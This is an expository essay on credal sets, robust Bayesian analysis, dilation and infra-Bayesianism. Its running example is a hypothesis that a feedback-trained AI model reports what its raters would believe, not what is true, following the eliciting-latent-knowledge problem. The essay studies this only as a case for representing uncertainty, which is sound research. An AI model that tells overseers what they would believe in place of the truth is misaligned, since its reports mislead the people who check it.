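# Imprecise probabilities, robust Bayes and infra-Bayesianism as ways to represent unresolved uncertainty

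## How a single prior can conceal ignorance

Bayesian inference starts by giving each of several hypotheses a probability, called its prior, and revises those probabilities as data arrive. If the data bear strongly on the question, the choice of prior soon stops mattering. When they don't, the final probability stays close to the prior, and a reader can't tell from that number alone how little the data contributed to it.

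A single prior can conceal ignorance. Imprecise probability, robust Bayesian analysis and infra-Bayesianism address this problem by replacing the single prior with a set of probability distributions.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability of a hypothesis before one takes the data into account is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The likelihood connects the two: it is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data actually observed. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, state the theorem in its usual form, in which the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the sum of that product over all the hypotheses. The sum is the same whichever hypothesis one asks about. So if one divides the posterior of H1 by the posterior of H2, it cancels, and for data D there remains

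P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable one hypothesis makes the data than the other does, and it is the only place where the data enter. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

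A predictor is a system that answers questions with probabilities and does not itself choose actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training one as the core of a design called Scientist AI. It would approximate the Bayesian posterior Pₙ = P₀( · | Dₙ), where P₀ is a prior over statements about the world and Dₙ is a dataset of n examples. A user who asks such a system about H1 sees the product in the earlier formula but not its two factors.

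### When the likelihood ratio is 1

Suppose the question concerns another AI model, which its developers trained on feedback from human raters. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the model reports what is true, and H2 the hypothesis that it reports what its raters would believe. The pair comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A second component answers questions about the vault. It could translate the system's own understanding into human language, or it could report what a human would conclude from the video. If the raters who label the training examples make no mistakes, both versions give the same answers on every example and so receive the same scores. Their answers differ only later, when someone tampers with a camera too cleverly for a human to notice.

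Suppose the predictor now sees a record of 10,000 yes-or-no answers from the model, all on items that raters can check correctly, so that the truth and the raters' belief coincide on each one. Under either hypothesis, the model errs occasionally, say on one item in twenty. H1 and H2 then give any such record exactly the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a prior of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for H1 stays the same after updating.

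The comparison case is an item on which the raters hold a false belief and an outside audit has established the truth. If the model gives the raters' answer, that answer is a slip under H1 (probability 0.05) but expected under H2 (probability 0.95), so the likelihood ratio of H1 to H2 is 1/19.

| Prior for H1 | Posterior after 10,000 checkable items | Posterior after one audited item | Posterior after three audited items |
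|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

Three items of the right kind bring a believer and a sceptic into near agreement, and ten thousand of the wrong kind do nothing.

Statisticians call a question non-identified when its rival answers give every possible dataset the same probability. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general result. If the unknowns are split into a part φ that governs the data and a part λ that does not affect the data once φ is fixed, then for any dataset the posterior distribution of λ given φ is the same as the prior distribution of λ given φ. However, if the value of φ limits the values that λ can take, learning φ indirectly gives some information about λ. In the rater case, this would happen if, for instance, rater-pleasing models were also known to be sloppier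 on easy items. The example assumes that they are not.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that better training data would not settle the matter for a large class of training methods. In its example, a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label are both optimal on that data, but they give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to detect. The theorem covers any training method that is indifferent between fully capable systems, provided that the evaluator never errs during training but would err somewhere outside it. Under these conditions, the method may produce the system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem does not give a probability for that outcome, so a predictor asked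 for one would have to get it from its prior.

Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes errors during training, and those errors follow a pattern a system can learn, every fully capable system ends up as the simulator. The question stays open when the labels are flawless. Someone may still argue that it is simpler for a system to translate its own understanding than to simulate a human, or the reverse, and Christiano and colleagues examine ways to favour the honest component in training on such grounds. Such an argument may be good, but it is about the prior, and a user who sees only the posterior cannot tell that the whole answer depends on that prior.

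### Two reports of 0.5

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and a predictor reports a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss. With an even prior, the same predictor also reports 0.5 for H1 after 10,000 checkable items. The reports are identical, but the coin tosses are evidence about the next toss, while the checkable items are not evidence about H1.

Philosophers distinguish the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) follows James Joyce in arguing that a single probability records the balance but not the weight, since a coin known to be fair and a coin one knows nothing about both get 0.5.

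Defenders of single probabilities reply that the weight of evidence shows up in how much the probability would move in response to new data. With a uniform prior over each coin's bias, ten heads in a row would raise the untested coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 11/12, about 0.92, by Laplace's rule of succession. The same run would raise the probability for the coin with 10,000 earlier tosses only to 5,011/10,012, or 0.5005. Brian Skyrms calls this property resiliency, and a predictor could in principle report it next to the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resiliency does not justify preferring a bet on the well-tested coin, because an agent who maximises expected value uses only the probability, which is 0.5 for both coins.

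The rater example raises a different problem for the reply. The probability of H1 stays at 0.5 however many checkable items one adds, so by this test it would count as the best supported of the three. Yet a single audited item lowers it to 0.05. Resiliency is always relative to a particular kind of data, so a system that reported it would have to specify which kind.

### Why an even spread is not ignorance

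Another way to defend the 0.5 is to hold that an even spread of probability is how ignorance should be expressed in numbers. This is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, recounts that Bayes and Laplace both relied on it. John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921 while criticising it heavily. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later championed a generalisation, the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with what one knows. For a finite list of alternatives, with nothing else known, that is again the even distribution.

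However, the answer depends on how one lists the hypotheses. With H1 and H2 listed, each gets 1/2. But H2 covers different cases: the model might report what a single rater would believe, or what the majority of a panel would believe. Listing those separately gives three hypotheses with 1/3 each. All three predict the same answers on items that every rater checks correctly, so the posterior for H1 stays at 1/3 after any amount of such data. Dividing H2 into nine lowers it to 1/10, even though nobody has learnt anything more about the model. Making the parts of H2 share its original 1/2 would mean treating the two-way division as the correct one, and the principle gives no reason to do that.

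The same problem is sharper for continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. If side length is uniformly distributed, the probability that a cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot exactly when its volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if volume is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/8. (Uniform face area gives 1/4.) Someone who knows nothing about the sides also knows nothing about the volumes, and no distribution is uniform over both. The problem also arises in climate science. Climate scientists can describe the same feature of a cloud by how long ice stays in it or by how fast the ice falls, and because the two are inversely related, a uniform distribution over the first is not uniform over the second.

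Jaynes tried to rescue the indifference principle by requiring that problems in which we have the same knowledge get the same probabilities, and by looking for the assignment that survives every such restatement. Sometimes there is exactly one, as with a prize behind one of three doors, where hardly anyone would dispute a probability of 1/3 for each door. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* calls the principle's validity undecided, because nobody has proved either that a consistent set of the required constraints exists or that none can. That may be right in general, but it is little help to a predictor that needs a prior now. Statisticians have worked on default priors since Harold Jeffreys, but according to Martin they have reached no consensus on which of them, if any, is correct.

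Martin also presents a result, the false confidence theorem of Balch and colleagues (2019), which suggests that the search for a neutral prior is misdirected. The theorem covers any procedure that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any probability and any frequency below 1, some false hypothesis will receive at least that probability at least that often. For example, the hypothesis that the quantity lies outside a tiny interval around its true value is false, but a continuous distribution will nearly always give it a probability close to 1. That hypothesis is contrived, but Martin maintains that the problem also affects ordinary-looking ones, and that the fault lies with using probabilities at all where there is no prior information. He represents complete ignorance about a hypothesis as a prior probability "between 0 and 1", which no single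 distribution can express.

### Three troubles

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its answers depend only on the prior, the model class and the data, not on the effects of those answers. They add that an honest posterior can still be mistaken because of "misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". These causes need to be distinguished when reporting ignorance, because they affect the posterior differently as data accumulate.

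The mildest case is too little data. In the table above, posteriors range from 0.006 to 0.32 after one audited item, and two more items bring them close together. A standard example in Sosa and colleagues shows how quickly the prior loses influence. Suppose we estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 from n observations, starting from a prior with mean μ and variance 1. The posterior mean is (μ + n × sample average) / (1 + n), so the prior mean has half the weight after one observation and less than one per cent after a hundred.

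With a non-identified question the gap never closes. A bad prior does lasting harm here, since nothing in the data can correct it.

The third problem is misspecification, which means that the hypothesis class omits the truth. Suppose the model in the example follows neither rule, and on 100 audited items where truth and rater belief differ, it gives the true answer 60 times. Each true answer multiplies the odds for H1 by 19 and each of the other 40 divides them by 19, so the likelihood ratio is 19²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all lead to near certainty that the model reports what is true with an error rate of one in twenty, although it gave false answers on 40 of the 100 items. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses with each other but does not check whether any of them is adequate. Comparing different priors would not reveal the problem here, because they all lead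 to nearly the same conclusion.

The three alternatives to a single prior were developed for different problems. Credal sets represent a state of belief by a set of distributions, for cases where the evidence is too thin to justify a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea from Keynes, who doubted in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value, through the philosopher Isaac Levi in the 1970s to the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book. Robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger did most to establish in the 1980s, reports the range of answers over a class of priors. When the data cannot identify the answer, collecting more data does not shrink this range. Econometricians often compute bounds directly, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what the data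 can identify. Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is for a learner whose hypotheses do not include the true environment.

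## Credal sets as a representation of belief

Suppose an outside audit will soon establish which of three rules the model in the rater example follows: reporting the truth, reporting what a single rater would believe, or reporting what the majority of a panel would believe. Someone who has studied similar models gives these rules probabilities of at least 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, and sees no grounds for being more precise. A single prior would have to choose one way of dividing the remaining 0.4 among the rules, whereas a credal set contains all the probability distributions that satisfy these bounds.

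### The set and its bounds

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any member assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the example, "truth" has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6, which it reaches when it receives all of the spare 0.4.

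A member that gives an event A its highest probability gives not-A its lowest, so

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A.

Mathematicians call this relation conjugacy. Here, "not truth" has a lower probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so "truth" has an upper probability of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, as found above. The lower probabilities of all events therefore determine all the upper probabilities.

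The same idea extends from events to payoffs. Suppose a contract pays 10 euros if the audit finds "truth", nothing for "single rater" and 5 euros for "panel". Its lower expectation, which Walley calls the "lower prevision", is the smallest expected value over the set, and its upper expectation is the largest. The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Infra-Bayesianism also takes a minimum over a set, but adds a constant offset to each member's expected value.

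To find these bounds one need not search the whole set. It is a triangle, and its three corners are the distributions that give all of the spare 0.4 to one rule:

| Corner | Truth (pays 10) | Single rater (pays 0) | Panel (pays 5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare 0.4 to truth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Spare 0.4 to single rater | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Spare 0.4 to panel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

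Every other member is a weighted average of these corners. Since an expected value is a sum of probabilities times payoffs, the member's expected payoff is the same weighted average of the corners' expected payoffs, 6.5, 2.5 and 4.5. For example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is halfway between the "truth" and "panel" corners, and its expected payoff is 5.5. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers being averaged, so the contract's expected payoff lies between 2.5 and 6.5.

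*Imprecise Probability Theory* (Antonucci, 2012) points out that this makes the computation a linear programming problem, for which standard algorithms exist. A credal set for a single yes-or-no question has at most two corners. With three or more outcomes, the number of corners has no limit and can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Exact bounds may therefore take a lot of computation for a predictor whose beliefs cover many connected statements.

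The vacuous set is the credal set that contains every distribution. Its corners are the distributions that make one outcome certain, so the contract's expectation ranges from 0 to 10, and the probability interval for every open question is 0 to 1. This representation of ignorance does not depend on how the hypotheses are listed. If "single rater" is divided into nine variants, the interval for "truth" is still 0 to 1. The vacuous set also avoids the cube factory problem, because the set of all distributions over side lengths is the same as the set of all distributions over volumes, expressed in a different variable.

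Requiring a credal set to be convex, however, can lose information about independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one distribution gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both treat X and Y as independent. The equal-weight average of the two gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each and a joint probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains both distributions must also contain this average, under which X is evidence for Y. Adding averages never changes a lower expectation, so the bounds stay the same, but X and Y are no longer independent under every distribution in the set.

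### Buying and selling prices

Walley interprets the lower and upper expectations of a contract as limits on the prices a person would accept. They would buy the contract at any price below the lower expectation and sell it at any price above the upper expectation. In the example, they would buy for less than 2.5 euros, sell for more than 6.5, and do neither at prices in between.

Bruno de Finetti, who founded the usual form of the betting interpretation of probability, assumed that someone who won't buy a bet at a given price must be happy to sell it at that price. This makes the buying and selling prices equal, giving a single fair price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on the alternative, that the two prices can differ. The assumption is strong because if one side of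 a bet has an expected value of e, the other has an expected value of −e. A person with a single probability must therefore find at least one side acceptable, and can't decline both on the grounds that they know too little.

Walley imposes two conditions on the prices. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates them with a game-show contestant, Jack, who is about to draw a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for a green ball, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The other pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he has spent 10,500 euros and can win at most 10,000. His prices violate the condition of avoiding sure loss. Writing P(f) for the highest buying price of a payoff f, the condition is that for any finite list of payoffs f₁, …, fₙ,

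max over outcomes of Σᵢ [fᵢ − P(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

so that no combination of purchases loses money in every outcome. (With infinitely many outcomes, the maximum becomes a supremum.)

The other condition, coherence, is stricter. Suppose Jack lowers his buying price for the second prize to 4,000 and says that he would sell that prize only for more than 6,000. Nothing here guarantees a loss, but his prices don't fit together. Buying the first prize for 5,000 leaves him with a gain of 5,000 on green, 0 on red and a loss of 5,000 on black. Selling the second prize for 5,000 leaves him with the same result on green and red and a loss of only 4,000 on black. Since he accepts the purchase, he should also accept the sale, and so his selling price cannot be higher than 5,000. In general, prices are coherent if

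max over outcomes of { Σᵢ [fᵢ − P(fᵢ)] − m [f₀ − P(f₀)] } ≥ 0

for every finite list of payoffs and every whole number m ≥ 0. Otherwise, Jack's other purchases would commit him to paying more for f₀ than the price he named.

If the set of payoffs contains all sums and multiples of its members, coherence reduces to three rules. A lower expectation is never less than the worst payoff. Multiplying a payoff by a positive number multiplies its lower expectation by the same number. The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, whereas for ordinary expectations the two are equal. For example, the contract that pays 10, 0 and 5 euros has a lower expectation of 2.5, and another that pays 0, 10 and 5 has a lower expectation of 3.5. Together they pay 10 euros whatever the audit finds, so the lower expectation of their sum is 10. The separate lower expectations add up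 to only 6 because each is calculated with a different distribution, the one that is worst for that contract.

Walley's prices and Levi's sets of distributions turn out to be the same theory. The envelope theorem states that buying prices are coherent exactly when some non-empty set of distributions has each price as its smallest expected value. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) apply it to Jack's buying prices of 5,000 and 4,000. In thousands of euros, the prices become two constraints on the probabilities of green, red and black:

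10 × P(green) + 5 × P(red) ≥ 5 and 5 × P(red) + 9 × P(black) ≥ 4.

Solving them gives a set with four corners, at (0.2, 0.8, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (5/9, 0, 4/9). The second prize has expected values of 4, 5, 4.5 and 4 at these corners. The smallest, 4, is Jack's buying price, and the largest, 5, is the selling price that coherence required. If prices lead to a sure loss, no distribution satisfies the corresponding constraints.

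By the theorem, anyone with coherent buying and selling prices already has a credal set, so there is no need to assume at the outset that belief is a set of distributions. The theorem also gives a mechanical test for any predictor that reports intervals. In one of Antonucci's examples, a statement has the interval 0.2 to 0.8 and its negation has 0.5 to 0.7. The distributions that satisfy both intervals all give the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, so the first interval overstates the uncertainty and should be narrowed to that range.

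Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, stresses that the correspondence is one-to-one only for expectations. Intervals for events can lose information. He considers a football match in which the home team's probability of winning is judged to be at most 1/2, a win at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. The set of distributions that satisfy these judgements is a triangle. One corner divides the probability evenly between a win and a draw, another gives a win 1/2 and the other two results 1/4 each, and the last gives every result 1/3. This gives intervals of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. But these intervals also allow a distribution that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6, so that a draw is more probable than a win. For a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, the lower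 expectation is 0 over the original set and −1/6 over the set reconstructed from the intervals. A predictor that reports only an interval for each outcome may therefore lose justified comparisons between outcomes.

Coherence is nevertheless a weak requirement. Miranda distinguishes a model's internal rationality, or consistency with itself, from its consistency with the available evidence, and coherence covers only the first. The vacuous set and an arbitrary single distribution are both coherent whatever the evidence, so a predictor could pass Walley's tests even if its predictions were far too precise or completely uninformative.

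Betting behaviour is also a doubtful guide to belief. Jon Williamson objects that a person might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, which would reveal little about what they believe. Mark Kaplan replies that forcing someone to name 0.8 does not give them a reason for 0.8. Adam Elga also objects that agents with two prices may turn down a sequence of bets that together guarantee a profit. If a predictor places no bets, we can use the prices at most to check its reports for consistency, and something else has to determine what the reports are about.

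### Evidence or incomplete elicitation

On the evidential reading, a credal set contains all the distributions compatible with the evidence. James Joyce pictures it as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Anna Mahtani's chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that whatever holds for every member holds for the person whose belief the committee represents. In the audit example, every member gives "panel" a probability of at most 0.5, so the person does too. But the members disagree about whether "truth" is more probable than "single rater", so the question of which the person finds more probable has no answer.

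Supporters of this reading disagree about whether imprecision is required. Joyce holds that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence warrants, so someone with little evidence would be irrational to settle on a probability of exactly 0.35. Others allow imprecise beliefs but do not require them. The difference matters for honest reporting because the second view also allows a predictor to report exactly 0.5 on a question it has no evidence about.

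A strict version of the obligation, which Mahtani calls the chance grounding thesis, requires the set to cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. If all one knows about a coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the interval for heads must be 0.2 to 0.8. This can be too strict, for example if one also knows that the coin came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a counterpart with the opposite bias. The coin's own chance could still be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, but the symmetry of the bag seems to justify a probability of 0.5, which Joyce's weaker version allows. Neither version applies directly to the audit, because a finished model has no physical chance of following one rule or another. For the audit, "compatible with the evidence" has to mean something like "not excluded by any reason one has", which is harder to define precisely.

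If the lower probability of A measures how far the evidence supports A, then the width of the interval measures how much support the evidence gives to neither A nor not-A. By conjugacy, the width equals 1 minus the lower probabilities of A and not-A, which is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4 for "truth" and always 0 for a single distribution. However, width does not measure the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Their conflict may justify a wide interval even though there is more evidence than if neither had spoken. A wide interval therefore shows that the evidence has not settled the question, but not whether the evidence is scarce or conflicting.

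A different reading treats the set as an incomplete record of a precise belief. The person has one probability for each statement but has lacked the introspection, time or computing power to determine it, and the set contains the candidates not yet ruled out. Levi and Walley both distinguish this case from indeterminacy, in which the person has no single probability for a statement.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows that the distinction has consequences. The urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to one on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". For someone who maximises expected value, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. So no hidden probability explains both preferences, and if they are reasonable, the belief behind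 them must be indeterminate. That last step is controversial, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people may instead sensibly suspect that whoever offers a bet knows something about the urn.

For an artificial predictor, the two readings have different remedies. If a network only approximates its posterior, training it several times may give different answers to the same question. This spread is a case of incomplete elicitation, and more computation should reduce it. The spread does not measure missing evidence. Ten perfectly trained copies would all answer 0.5 to the rater question because they share the same prior.

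### The precise alternative

Defenders of a single prior can build Skyrms's resiliency, described in the previous section, into a full alternative to credal sets, in which a distribution over probabilities records the weight of evidence. A forecaster who doesn't know a coin's bias θ can describe that uncertainty with a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). After h heads and t tails it becomes Beta(α + h, β + t), and the probability of heads on the next toss is α/(α + β). The two cases below give the same forecast but differ in everything else:

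| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(5000, 5000) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same probability after one more head | 0.667 | 0.50005 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.29 | 0.005 |

One toss changes the forecast by 1/6 in the first column and by about 0.00005 in the second, over 3,000 times less. A predictor can calculate and report this change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a dilemma. Averaging the candidate probabilities p(X) with their second-order weights μ(p) gives a single number, p*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X). If only p* guides decisions, the extra layer has no effect on them beyond determining p*. If the layer affects decisions in any other way, the theory departs from orthodox Bayesianism as much as credal sets do. This is a fair point about agents, but it has less force against a predictor, which can report the whole distribution. For the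 coin, that report is arguably better than an interval because it also shows which biases are likely. The question of whether to add another layer arises for credal sets with exact boundaries as well as for second-order probabilities, so it doesn't favor credal sets. The encyclopedia takes the pragmatic view that one should add only as many layers as the problem needs.

The alternative fails, however, on a non-identified question. In the rater example, items that the raters can check never change the odds between H1 (the model reports the truth) and H2 (it reports what its raters would believe). Over all possible datasets D of such items, the expected movement is therefore

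Σ_D P(D) × |P(H1 | D) − P(H1)| = 0

for any prior and any amount of data. Now consider a coin that one knows for certain to be fair. The forecast for its next toss is also 0.5, and the expected movement from further tosses is also 0. A predictor that reported both numbers would give identical reports about a question on which it has no evidence and one on which it knows all there is to know about the chance.

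A defender might then suggest reporting the spread of the second-order distribution instead of the expected movement. Let q be the unknown "correct" probability of H1, with a Beta(1, 1) distribution. The probability of a dataset D given q is q × P(D | H1) + (1 − q) × P(D | H2). Both hypotheses give D the same probability, so this equals P(D | H1) for every q. The data therefore leave the distribution of q unchanged, and its standard deviation stays at 0.29. This looks right, because the reported uncertainty persists.

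However, the figure of 0.29 came from the choice of Beta(1, 1). A second predictor that starts with Beta(5000, 5000) for q will always report a spread of 0.005. Both predictors assign the same joint probability to H1 and any data, including audited items, because that probability depends only on the mean of q, which is 0.5 for both. No observation of this model could therefore show which spread is better. A coin's bias is a physical property that tosses gradually reveal, but a single model either follows the rule or doesn't, so it has no corresponding property for q to describe. If q instead stood for the share of truth-reporters among many models trained in the same way, audits of some of those models would provide evidence about q, and the precise approach would work as it does for the coin.

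By contrast, if the members of a credal set give H1 probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the interval is still 0.1 to 0.9 after 10,000 checkable items, and the report still shows its width of 0.8. The data did not determine that width either, and 0.4 to 0.6 would have been just as arbitrary. But the evidential reading at least supplies a rule: include every distribution that the evidence does not exclude. If it excludes none, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Defenders of a second-order distribution have no comparable rule for choosing the spread of q. The obvious candidate is to spread the probability evenly over all values of q, but that applies the principle of indifference again, this time to q.

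## Updating a credal set, with dilation and inertia

In the rater example, the interval for H1 stayed at 0.1 to 0.9 after 10,000 checkable items because those items didn't change the probability that any member of the set assigned to H1. The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately, which Walley calls the generalised Bayes rule. Critics object to two of its consequences. An interval can widen whatever the evidence turns out to be (dilation), and a very wide interval can fail to narrow however much informative evidence arrives (inertia).

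### Bayes' rule for each member

Let C be a credal set and E the evidence. Member-by-member updating replaces every distribution P in C with P( · | E), so

lower probability of A given E = min over P in C of P(A and E) / P(E)

and the upper probability is the corresponding maximum.

In the audit example, the three corners gave "truth" and "single rater" probabilities of (0.6, 0.3), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.3). If the auditors first announce that the model does not follow the panel, the updated probabilities of "truth" at the corners are 0.6/0.9, 0.2/0.9 and 0.2/0.5, so its interval moves from 0.2–0.6 to 0.22–0.67. Updating the corners is enough because any other member's updated probability is a weighted average of theirs. The interval is now slightly wider, but it would have shrunk to 0 if the auditors had found that the model does follow the panel. Widening after one possible finding is no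 stranger than a single probability moving from 0.9 to 0.5 after a surprising result.

The rule requires the evidence E to have a positive lower probability, since otherwise updating some member would mean dividing by zero. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* lists three ways to deal with such members: discard them, admit only priors that never give 0 to anything possible, or treat conditional probability as basic, so that it needs no division. The vacuous set gives a lower probability of 0 to any evidence that was not certain beforehand, so it violates the requirement for all such evidence. Discarding the members that give E probability 0 still leaves, for every outcome compatible with E, distributions that put almost all their probability on that outcome after updating. Every question that E does not settle therefore still gets the interval from 0 to 1.

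### A fair coin that dilates

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and let p be a proposition that has nothing to do with the toss and whose probability q may be anything from 0 to 1. The credal set has one member for each value of q, and every member treats the toss and p as independent:

| | p true | p false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Tails | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |

A person who knows both the result of the toss and the truth about p now announces either "heads if and only if p" or "heads if and only if not p". The first announcement is true if the coin landed heads and p is true, or if it landed tails and p is false. Its probability is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q, so the update is well defined, and

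P(heads | heads if and only if p) = (q/2) / (1/2) = q.

After the opposite announcement, the probability of heads is 1 − q. Every member's probability of heads was exactly 0.5 before the announcement, but after either announcement the members' probabilities cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the evidence had already confined q to between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval for heads would widen only to that range.

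Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* describes how the philosopher Roger White used such a case in 2009 to argue for a return to single probabilities. In his version, p is the proposition that a second coin, of unknown bias, lands on its black side. It seems odd that you could learn anything about a fair coin by hearing that it matches something you know nothing about. You also know in advance that you will end up with the interval from 0 to 1. Under the Reflection principle, you should adopt now the opinion you know your better-informed future self will hold, so you should give up 0.5 before any announcement. This conflicts with the Principal Principle, under which you should match your belief to the known chance, which is 0.5 here because the first coin is fair.

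In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed when dilation can happen. *Demystifying Dilation*, by Pedersen and Wheeler, restates their results using the ratio P(A and E) / [P(A) × P(E)], which is 1 if A and E are independent, above 1 if they are positively correlated and below 1 if they are negatively correlated. When A dilates, any member of the set that reaches the new lower bound must have a ratio below 1, and any that reaches the new upper bound must have a ratio above 1. If the set is closed and convex, some member must have a ratio of exactly 1. For the coin and the first announcement, the ratio is (q/2) / (1/4) = 2q, which runs from 0 to 2.

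The calculation answers the first part of White's objection. Although the toss is independent of p under every member, it is independent of the announcement only under the member with q = 1/2. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of p would, unsurprisingly, become 90 per cent sure of heads on hearing "heads if and only if p". If the toss and the announcement were independent under every member, no dilation could occur.

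Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper when the set correctly represents what one knows about how the events are connected, and improper otherwise. Their clear example of proper dilation is a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 1/2, so after the second toss lands heads, the probability that the first landed heads can be anything from 0 to 1.

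Pedersen and Wheeler find White's case less clear. They agree that the toss and the announcement are dependent, but propose a model in which the announcement still leaves heads at 0.5. This is hard to combine with member-by-member updating. Suppose a member of the credal set gives heads 0.5 both before and after the announcement "heads if and only if p", and gives the announcement itself probability m. Then "heads and p" and "tails and not p" each get m/2, which leaves (1 − m)/2 for "tails and p". The probability of p is therefore m/2 + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2. If this holds for every member, the set gives p a precise probability of 0.5, although the example was about complete ignorance of p. Pedersen and Wheeler use one set of joint distributions for what the announcement implies about the toss and a different one for what the toss implies about the announcement, so no single credal set represents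 the whole state of belief.

It seems better to accept the dilation. After the announcement "heads if and only if p", every member of the credal set gives heads the same probability as p. After the opposite announcement, every member gives heads the same probability as not-p. The interval for heads is 0 to 1 in both cases, but the two states of belief are different. James Joyce therefore answers the argument from Reflection by saying that there is no single future belief to adopt in advance. A predictor that reported only the interval would hide this difference, so it should also report, in the first case, that heads is true if and only if p is.

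An unchanged interval can be just as misleading. In another of Pedersen and Wheeler's examples, a thick coin lands black side up with probability 0.3, white side up with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. Someone announces the colour after each toss, but if the coin lands on its edge, they choose which colour to announce in a way you don't know. The probability that they announce "black" on the second toss ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, both before and after you hear the first announcement. Yet the announcer may be linking the two announcements, and some members of the set treat them as dependent.

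### Opinion loss without probabilities

Eva and Stern argue that dilation can also occur without sets of probabilities. They assume only that a person can judge one proposition at least as plausible as another, or make no judgement about the pair. After learning E, the person compares A with B by comparing "A and E" with "B and E".

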